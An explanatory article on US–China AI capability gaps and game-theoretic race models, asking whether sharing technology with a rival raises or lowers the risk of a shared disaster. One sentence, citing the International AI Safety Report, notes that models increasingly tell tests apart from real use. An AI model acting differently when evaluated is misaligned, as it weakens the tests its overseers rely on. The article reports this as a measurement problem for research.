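# Does Sharing AI Technology with a Rival Make an AI Race Safer or More Dangerous?

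## What does it mean to narrow an AI capability gap by sharing?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. In 2026, most writers have in mind the race between developers in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) and developers in China (among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, also called Z.ai). Whoever is ahead can guard its advantage, as businesses and armies normally do, or share part of it with a competitor that is behind. AI may be different from other technologies because a faulty system could do damage far from the company that built it, and the hurry of the race may cause someone to build it badly. Researchers disagree about whether sharing with a rival would make such an accident more or less likely.

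The competitor with the more capable AI is the leader, and the one behind it is the laggard. The United States currently leads China on broad tests of AI models. The capability gap, or lead, is how far the leader is ahead. Analysts measure it in months or test scores, or in abstract units of knowledge when they model races mathematically. If a Chinese model from June does as well as an American model from January, the gap is five months.

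Both sides face a safety-performance trade-off, a choice between making faster or greater progress and lowering the chance of a disaster. A company that spends two months testing a finished model before releasing it gives up two months of sales and two months of its head start. Cutting corners means accepting a higher chance of disaster for a better chance of winning.

An AI race carries more risk of a shared disaster, in which one competitor's failure harms all of them, than an ordinary contest for market share does. If a Chinese developer lost control of a system that then crippled power grids worldwide, Americans would lose power too, however far ahead their own labs were. So the leader has a selfish reason to care how careful its rival is.

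Enmity is how bad a competitor thinks it would be for the other side to win, on a scale from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A government with an enmity of 0.5 rates its rival's victory halfway between its own victory and a disaster, so it would rather win with a system that has a 40% chance of disaster than let the rival win safely. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. Two labs that skip safety tests are in equilibrium if either would lose the race by testing alone, even if each would prefer that both tested.

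### Sharing, and the other ways a gap closes

Sharing means that the leader voluntarily transfers knowledge, models, chips or access to the laggard. A gap can also close without the leader deciding to share. The laggard's own researchers may catch up, or its spies may steal a model or the methods behind it. The laggard can also put millions of questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, is voluntary, but it works quite differently from a deal between two rivals because the developer doesn't choose who receives the model and has little control over them afterwards.

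These other channels seem to matter a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't follow the path set by American ones. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which started from computing power. The top US labs have access to roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Evidence for that second step is scarce, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese labs deny the distillation charge. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, about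 half of the lead the United States might have had is already gone, without any American having decided to share it or any Chinese lab having promised anything in return.

A leader that does decide to share has several quite different things to offer:

- Safety methods, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and tools for monitoring a model in use. These might make the laggard's system safer without making it more capable, though people dispute how cleanly the two come apart.
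- Access to a model through an interface that the leader runs. The leader can watch what the laggard does and cut the connection, but every answer is also possible material for distillation.
- Chips, which a seller can stop supplying but can't easily take back.
- Algorithms, meaning the methods for designing and training models. Nobody can unlearn these, and the laggard can apply them to models that the leader never sees.
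- Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, run it on private machines and train the safeguards out of it.

Conditional sharing continues only while the receiver keeps to agreed limits. The giver must be able to stop providing what it shares, so access and chips are better suited to conditional sharing than algorithms or weights.

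### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmark tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

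A second comparison is between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's interface. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. American developers can therefore shut off access to their leading models, but nearly all the leading Chinese models can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

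In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The high end comes from attacks on simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks, and it warns against applying either number to other skills. Its American counterpart, the Center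 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed US models.

Figures from the last quarter of 2026 suggest, if anything, a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October that puts Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber. That result comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the lag grew after July. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of general tests. In late November, Ahmed forecast that the gap might reach nine months. He also cited scores of 65 for the United States and 47 for China on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

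Readers of that year's news could easily have concluded that the gap had nearly closed. The Next Web (2026) reported a 2.7% gap in March, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), reporting on a Bloomberg Businessweek comparison, described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as practically level with Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost.

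Percentages like these can be misleading. Stanford's 2.7% compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap but leave that preference rate the same. On the Artificial Analysis scores that Ahmed cites, the shortfall is 28%. Votes and routine tasks may also fail to measure the hardest skills. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

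### Why a gap of a few months is hard to measure

Months are a better unit, but the number of months depends on how and when the gap is measured. Scores jump when new models come out, so a trailing model's score almost never equals that of an earlier leader. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can count from the next-better model, count from the next-worse one, or fit smooth curves to both sides and compare those, and the answers differ. The gap also changes with the date of measurement. In Epoch's May table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, a level that the US frontier passed with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026, and more than six months behind by 28 May.

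Statistical choices matter as much. For essentially the same set of models, the estimated lag is four, six or about seven months, depending on the method. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. The lag can also be estimated from the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

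Part of the trouble is that the time since the leader was at the laggard's current level doesn't measure how far behind the laggard is now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

Most of the known errors make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concluded that the public ones understate the open–closed gap by almost a factor of two. Release dates also leave out whatever American labs keep for internal use, and a personal estimate in ChinaTalk adds two months to the US lead for this. Some errors make the gap look too large. AISI made no special effort to get the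 best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underrated them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems that make any single number less reliable. Capabilities are "jagged", so a model may excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, and models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. The US–China gap in late 2026 seems to be six to nine months, though both ends of that range are quite uncertain.

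### Two claims about a lead, and three effects of sharing

Some argue that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer nine months ahead can stop for three months to fix a fault and still finish first, but one that is only a month ahead can't. On hacking, AISI argues more narrowly that while only closed models have a given skill, defenders with access to them can prepare before it becomes available without safeguards. Anthropic argues for protecting the American lead through tighter export controls and action against distillation, though as an American developer it would also profit from both. On this view, sharing gives up time the leader could have spent on safety. This assumes that the leader would use the time that way, which is doubtful. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, treated a lead of this size as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours quotes him as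 saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

The opposing claim is that a rival left behind is dangerous. Parts of this argument appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Karl Mueller counts technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make the status quo more attractive than an attack. These are specialists' arguments, not empirical tests. Brundage's point about safety can also be used against sharing, which could make a rivalry fiercer by bringing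 a beaten competitor back into it.

Both claims could be true, because one concerns the leader's care and the other the laggard's. The leader might hurry if its lead shrinks. A laggard with a real chance of keeping up might stop gambling with safety, or it might start to race when it would otherwise have given up. Sharing can also increase the number of actors that hold dangerous systems, since the laggard may pass on or leak what it receives, and AISI notes that the public release of weights is permanent. Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to mean that nobody can confine AI's strong offensive cyber capabilities to benign users any longer, and he agreed.

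These effects can offset one another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leader's system has a 2% chance of causing a shared disaster and the laggard's has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. Suppose the leader then shares its technology and hurries, doubling its own risk to 4%, while the laggard relaxes and halves its risk to 5%. The total falls to 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%. But if a copy also reaches a third developer whose risk is 5%, the total rises to 13.4%, which is higher than if the leader had not shared.

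## Why would a larger lead make the leader more careful?

The claim that a lead gives the leader room for caution has had a mathematical form since 2013, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published *Racing to the Precipice*, a short model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The team that finishes first gains a great deal if its system is safe, but an unsafe system may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Several later models of AI races start from this one. The model also gives fairly exact conditions under which sharing would make the leader less careful.

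### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, c, which covers whatever helps it build AI quickly, such as talent, money and computing power. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm, whatever their safety levels.

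A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, it values a rival's success at 0.2.

Capability and safety share a scale, so the laggard could cancel a lead of 0.4 by giving up 0.4 of safety. To convert months into these units, an analyst would have to know how long going from no precautions to complete safety would delay a developer. If the delay were 15 months, a six-month lead would equal 0.4. If it were only three months, the same lead would equal 2, and the leader could take every precaution and still finish first. An American lead of six to nine months could therefore be ample or far too short, depending on the length of this delay, which is harder to estimate than the lead itself.

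### How the lead sets the leader's safety

The result about leads applies when every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and the laggard's enmity is 0.8. If the leader aimed for complete safety, the laggard could win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. It would do so because winning would give it nearly a 60% chance of a success worth 1, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.2.

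The leader can prevent this only by being less careful itself. If it lowers its safety to 0.7, the laggard can still win with a safety of 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3, while losing would bring it only 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.5, the laggard can win only with a safety of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Losing would bring it the same amount, 0.5 × 0.2, so it gains nothing by winning. The leader has no reason to go below 0.5, since it already wins and any further cut would only make its own system more dangerous.

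In general, the laggard can beat a leader with safety s only by reducing its own safety to just under s − Δ, where Δ is the lead. Its expected payoff from winning is then about s − Δ, and its payoff from losing is s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety therefore rises in proportion to its lead and falls as enmity grows. When the lead equals or exceeds the enmity, the leader takes every precaution and s stays at 1.

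The laggard is much less careful than the leader in this equilibrium. In the example, it is just behind the leader and has a safety of 0.1, so if it won, its system would cause a disaster nine times out of ten. Its low safety doesn't add to the danger, because the laggard always loses.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is µ/(n + 1). Dividing that by e gives the leader's average safety, so as long as µ is below e, the average risk of disaster is

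1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

With µ at 0.6 and e at 0.8, the risk is 75% for two teams and 87.5% for five. The risk is higher with five teams because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. If µ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and a longer formula applies. Raising µ to 2 lowers the risk to 35% for two teams and 60% for five. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but adding teams raises the risk whatever the inputs are.

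### What sharing does to the result

Sharing technology with the laggard shortens the lead, so if nothing else changes, it makes the leader less careful. It might also lower the laggard's enmity, which would make the leader more careful. The table applies the formula to a leader that gives away half of its 0.4 lead.

| | Lead | Laggard's enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
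| Before sharing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead halved, enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Lead halved, enmity down by a quarter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Lead halved, enmity halved | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead halved, enmity down by three quarters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |

Sharing leaves the leader as careful as before only if it reduces enmity by at least the same proportion as the lead. If the leader gives away a tenth of its lead, enmity has to fall by at least a tenth. If it gives away the whole lead, enmity has to disappear. The exception is a leader with a larger lead than it needs to take every precaution. With a lead of 1 and an enmity of 0.8, it could give away 0.2 and be just as careful, even if enmity didn't fall.

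Armstrong and colleagues provide the premises for this rule but don't derive it. They list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They treat lower enmity as simply beneficial and don't work out how sharing technology would affect the lead.

It also has to be the laggard's enmity that falls. The model gives every team the same level of enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's, because the laggard is the one deciding whether to gamble on a win. If a technology deal between Washington and Beijing made Americans feel better about China but left the Chinese government as worried as ever about an American victory, it would shorten the lead without making the race safer.

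Enmity in this sense can fall without anyone becoming friendlier, because it measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. Suppose the laggard values its own victory at 100, defeat at 20 and a disaster at 0. Defeat is 80 points worse than victory and a disaster is 100 points worse, so enmity is 0.8. If the laggard then learns that a disaster would be much worse than it thought and lowers its value to −100, defeat is still 80 points worse than victory but a disaster is now 200 points worse, so enmity falls to 0.4. A leader might therefore offset the effect of a halved lead by showing a rival's engineers how badly the leader's own systems can fail.

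The model can't be used to determine whether real transfers reduce enmity enough, which is an empirical question. The requirement looks demanding. A leader eight months ahead that gives away two months of its lead would have to cut the laggard's enmity by a quarter, for example from 0.8 to 0.6. The reduction would also have to last. A new government or a crisis over Taiwan could restore the old hostility within weeks, and the leader would then face it with a shorter lead.

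Theft or distillation is worse for the leader's safety than a gift that closes the gap by the same amount, because it creates no goodwill to offset the lost lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has removed about half of the potential American lead. If that estimate is right and Chinese enmity hasn't changed, the situation corresponds to the second row of the table.

A leader that tries to lengthen its lead faces the same calculation in reverse. Suppose export controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but the laggard sees them as a sign of what an American victory would be like, and its enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader's safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.44. So the model doesn't support every measure that widens the lead, though people who cite it for the dangers of a close race may think it does.

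### What the model can't show

Each team in the race sets its safety level only once, and the highest score wins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others, but they don't model this process. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. A one-shot game also can't include conditional sharing, which needs at least two rounds.

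A more serious problem for the question of sharing is that the laggard never wins in this model. The leader knows exactly how capable the laggard is and can always pick a safety level that keeps it just ahead. The laggard's willingness to gamble limits how careful the leader can be, but the laggard never actually gambles. It might if the winner were uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the winner uncertain and finds cases in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. The assumption that losers do no harm also matters, because in reality a laggard that finished second with a dangerous system would still have it.

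The model also excludes enmity above 1, where a competitor would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. Even at an enmity of exactly 1, the laggard chooses zero safety in equilibrium, because it considers defeat as bad as a disaster and so loses nothing by taking risks.

These omissions bias the model towards guarding the lead. It leaves out any harm a desperate laggard might do, so a larger lead can only help or, beyond a certain point, make no difference. The model gives a reason why sharing could make the leader less careful, but no reason to think that leaving the laggard far behind is safe, because the laggard takes no actions in it.

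The model also idealises the leader's behaviour. The leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it gives up its whole lead for safety, or as much of it as complete safety requires. A company that earned more the further ahead it was would have to weigh safety against those earnings, and might give up much less of its lead. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), recommends the findings as a guide only "should these results persist in more realistic models".

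### Sharing the prize instead of the technology

A leader might be able to lower the stakes of the race without giving up its lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an option to the same model. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. This lowers the stakes because the winner keeps less of the profits and some of the money goes to things the losers value too.

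The effect depends on the share of the prize that the firms pledge, τ, and on what they think of the causes. Bova and colleagues measure the second on the same scale as enmity. A "donation enmity" of 0.4 means that a firm considers it 40% as bad as a disaster for the prize to go to those causes. Writing d for donation enmity, the clause multiplies ordinary enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and the leader's safety is then its unchanged lead divided by this smaller enmity, again capped at 1.

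In the earlier example the lead was 0.4, enmity was 0.8 and the leader's safety was 0.5. If the firms pledge 62.5% of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4, the multiplier is 0.375/0.75, or one half. Enmity drops to 0.4, which equals the lead, so the leader can choose complete safety. The clause also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, because the leader keeps 0.375 of the prize, values the donated part at 0.625 × 0.6, or another 0.375, and faces no risk of disaster.

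By comparison, the leader that shared technology halved both its lead and the laggard's enmity, and ended up no better or worse off. In this model, then, promising part of the prize is better than sharing part of the technology, because the promise gives the laggard less reason to gamble and leaves the lead unchanged.

Firms would have to want to sign the clause, and Bova and colleagues find that they often would. For example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 2, both gain from pledging the entire prize if their donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Firms will accept causes they like less when the race is more dangerous, whether because there are more competitors, more enmity or less difference in skill. They usually wouldn't want to quit after learning who was ahead, either. If the leader isn't already completely safe, some version of the clause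 benefits every firm whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less.

The clause would be hard to put into practice, partly because it takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, and the laggard has no reason to relax if it expects the winner to break the promise. They also assume that the prize can be divided. That is reasonable for profits, but a donation can't so easily reassure a state that worries about its rival's military superiority, and the paper leaves competitors other than firms to future research.

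A more recent model offers some support for lowering the stakes, though it doesn't test the effect of a lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies three identical AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making their systems more capable. None starts ahead, and Gan lists observable leads among the model's omissions. The labs' safety effort is fixed, so they can reduce the danger only by slowing down. In the main scenario, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of the value at stake for the labs, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Reducing the prize to a quarter of that value lowers the chance to about 49%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

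Gan's model seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model about what happens when sharing closes a gap completely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of zero is the worst case, in which the leader takes no precautions if there is any enmity. But if Gan's three labs publish all their capability findings immediately, they slow to the pace they would choose together under a binding common rule. The dangerous period of development then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

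The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what labs can do after the gap closes. In the older model, teams with equal capabilities can still get ahead by cutting corners. Gan's labs can't, because each new finding reaches the others immediately, so a lab that speeds up raises the danger for everyone without improving its own chance of winning. The 75% risk applies to three equal labs that keep their work private. If rivals shared technology once and then went back to private research, their situation would therefore be much closer to the dangerous case than to the safe one. Gan notes that publication delays and secret research would bring back part of the contest, but does not consider that published findings could reach foreign rivals, which is the case that matters most between the United States and China.

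## When does a laggard give up, and when does it gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states competing for a risky technology such as an AI weapon. The laggard can win this race, unlike the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Either state can use its technology at any time, even if the other's is better. The laggard may stay out of the race or gamble on a technology it barely understands, depending on how much it minds losing and how well its weaker technology works.

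### How the race works

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of each period it has some chance of moving up a level. In each period it can wait or use the technology. A state at level 2 can use either the most capable version it can build (full use) or a weaker version that it understands better (reduced use). A state at level 1 can build only the weaker version, so using it counts as full use.

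Using the technology can win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both sides, or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. More capable versions are more likely to win but riskier. Stafford and colleagues compare this to President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. That made a quick defence more likely, but it raised the risk that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

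The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. After a disaster, both get −1. These are the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, each reduced by one.

Knowledge matters because it makes the same capability safer. In one of the paper's examples, each full use has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and each reduced use has a 1% chance. Suppose the weaker version has a 14% chance of ending the race, through either a win or a disaster. A state at level 2 makes reduced use of its capability when it uses this version, so it has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 1 makes full use of its capability when it uses the same version, so it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster.

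### Three kinds of race

The paper's Proposition 2 compares a race with a gap, where one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a tie at level 2. Let p be the chance that the weaker version ends the race when a state uses it, and let x be enmity times p. Write δ₁ for the risk of disaster from reduced use. There is then a threshold τ such that:

- if x ≤ 2δ₁, there is no risk of disaster in either race;
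- if 2δ₁ < x ≤ τ, both races are risky and the tie is riskier;
- if x > τ, both races are risky and the gap is riskier.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for technologies whose risk is low in reduced use and intermediate in full use, provided knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. When the model has several equilibria, they compare the safest ones.

The lower limit comes from two tied states deciding whether to wait. If both wait until one reaches level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Using the weaker version gives a state a chance p of escaping that expected loss, but also a chance δ₁ of a disaster. The state gains only if p × e/2 > δ₁, which is equivalent to x > 2δ₁.

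The laggard's decision whether to gamble determines the upper limit. For a laggard that will almost certainly lose if it does nothing, 86 out of 100 gambles with the weaker version change nothing, and the other 14 replace a likely defeat with 11 disasters and 3 wins. With an enmity of 0.9, 14 defeats would do the laggard 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 units of harm, more than the 11 units from the disasters, so it gambles. With an enmity of 0.5, the defeats would do only 7 units of harm, so it stays out. The threshold is therefore close to the full-use risk. Solving the model with these numbers gives a threshold of about 0.11.

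So a laggard can rationally take a gamble that is almost four times as likely to end in disaster as in victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a conjecture, and the model shows only that such a choice would be consistent with very high enmity.

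Stafford and colleagues' chart shows where the three kinds of race occur but not the risks at each point. The table gives the chance that the race ever ends in disaster, calculated from their rules and the chart's settings, including a 1% chance per period that each state moves up a level.

| Chance that the weaker version ends the race (p) | Enmity | x | What the laggard does while behind | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
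|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.021 | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.070 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 | Waits | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.126 | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

In the last row, gambling raises the laggard's chance of winning the race from about 3% to 11% and the chance of a shared disaster from about 7% to 41%.

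### What sharing would do

If the leader shares enough knowledge to bring the laggard up to level 2, the risk in the last row of the table falls from 41% to 6.8%, because the laggard can now compete with a version it understands. In the second row, the same transfer doubles the risk from 3.4% to 6.8%, because both states had been waiting for safe technology and each now worries enough about the other to start using the weaker version. With an enmity of 0.5, the transfer barely changes the risk, since the leader was already using the weaker version and a second careful user adds little more.

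At these settings, sharing seems to offer a lot to gain and little to lose, but other settings can change that. Stafford and colleagues also consider a technology whose weaker version ends the race half the time and whose stronger version does so 95% of the time. With an enmity of 0.3 and a full-use risk of about 18%, a laggard stays out while it is behind, but tied rivals both choose full use. Bringing the laggard level therefore raises the risk from about 9% to 19%.

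A small transfer could be worse than either a large one or none. In the last two rows of the table, where enmity is 0.9, the laggard doesn't gamble on a weaker version that ends the race 12% of the time, but it does gamble on one that ends it 14% of the time. The risk then rises from 7.8% to 41%, although the laggard is still at level 1. The model gives both states the same odds with the weaker version, but the jump comes from the laggard's decision. A leader that shares technology in instalments might therefore take a harmless laggard through a dangerous stage before the laggard becomes cautious again. The leader would also find it hard to know when that stage had begun. With p at 0.14, the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79, and no government can measure a rival's enmity that precisely.

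Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. If sharing technology also improved relations, it could therefore do some good even where closing the gap alone would do harm. Sharing safety research might not help, since states may respond to a safer technology by using versions they had been avoiding.

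The results are similar with three states. The race is safest with one leader and two laggards when either enmity or the performance of the weaker version is fairly low, and with a three-way tie when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement. A deal in which the United States brought China level and left every other country behind would resemble this race with two leaders. Stafford and colleagues suspect, though, that more competitors generally mean more risk, because each has less hope of winning with a safe technology.

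Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the model as general advice to shrink or widen gaps between rivals. When a laggard is about to gamble, an outside country could make the race safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard quits. The model supports both policies, but Stafford and colleagues think there may be better options, such as building institutions that create trust, or using rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying the technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares discoveries in others.

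### What economists found about patent races

Economists had been studying laggards in patent races for decades before anyone modelled an AI race. In a patent race, firms compete to make an invention, and the first to succeed gets most of the profit. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead can make a rival quit. They assumed that the two firms would lose money if both stayed in to the end, and that the laggard could never overtake the leader in accumulated knowledge. The leader will then be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The laggard can foresee that it will have to leave, so it never starts, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

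The laggard has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. In another of their examples, each firm can advance by one or two steps per period without seeing what the other is currently doing, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, while tied firms near the finish both take two steps. A firm one step behind may quit or take two steps. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two, the laggard quits with a probability of 60% and otherwise takes two steps to try to tie. The leader takes only one step 60% of the time, because the extra expense of two would be wasted if the laggard has quit.

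In later models, a wide gap also reduces competition. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the laggard and that both make more effort as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise found that both firms step up their research if the laggard catches up.

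*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) provides some supporting evidence from 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. It measures innovation by patents, giving more weight to frequently cited ones, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell. The paper's explanation is that competition pushes level rivals to innovate to get ahead of each other, but discourages laggards, which would gain less by catching up. In its model, if firms can't copy each other for free, moving from the least to the most competition raises each level firm's rate of innovation by 41% and lowers a laggard's by 20%. In the data, industries whose firms were technologically close also innovated more at any given level of competition. But the data don't cover leaders giving technology to laggards, and patents don't measure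 how carefully a firm works.

For AI, this research suggests that closing a gap would make both sides work harder, which is a reason to worry about sharing. But the patent-race models leave out the risk of a shared disaster. A firm that loses has wasted its research money, and a firm that hurries doesn't endanger its rival. Two level rivals might also work at full speed and still take fewer risks than a laggard, because each can hope to win without taking them. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, fix the rate at which knowledge grows, so their tied rivals can become more careful but can't speed up.

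Fudenberg and Koh's later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which research creates a risk of disaster for both firms. According to Gan, the firms in that model can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The size of the risk therefore also affects whether evenly matched rivals hurry.

### Can a laggard still win from behind?

A laggard would gamble only if it thought the gamble could work. Stafford and colleagues assume it can. In their model, a state may win with weaker technology, and its chance of doing so when it gets a turn doesn't depend on how far behind it is. They acknowledge that this assumption is crucial. In a race where the laggard eventually gives up, they would expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the point where it is about to give up.

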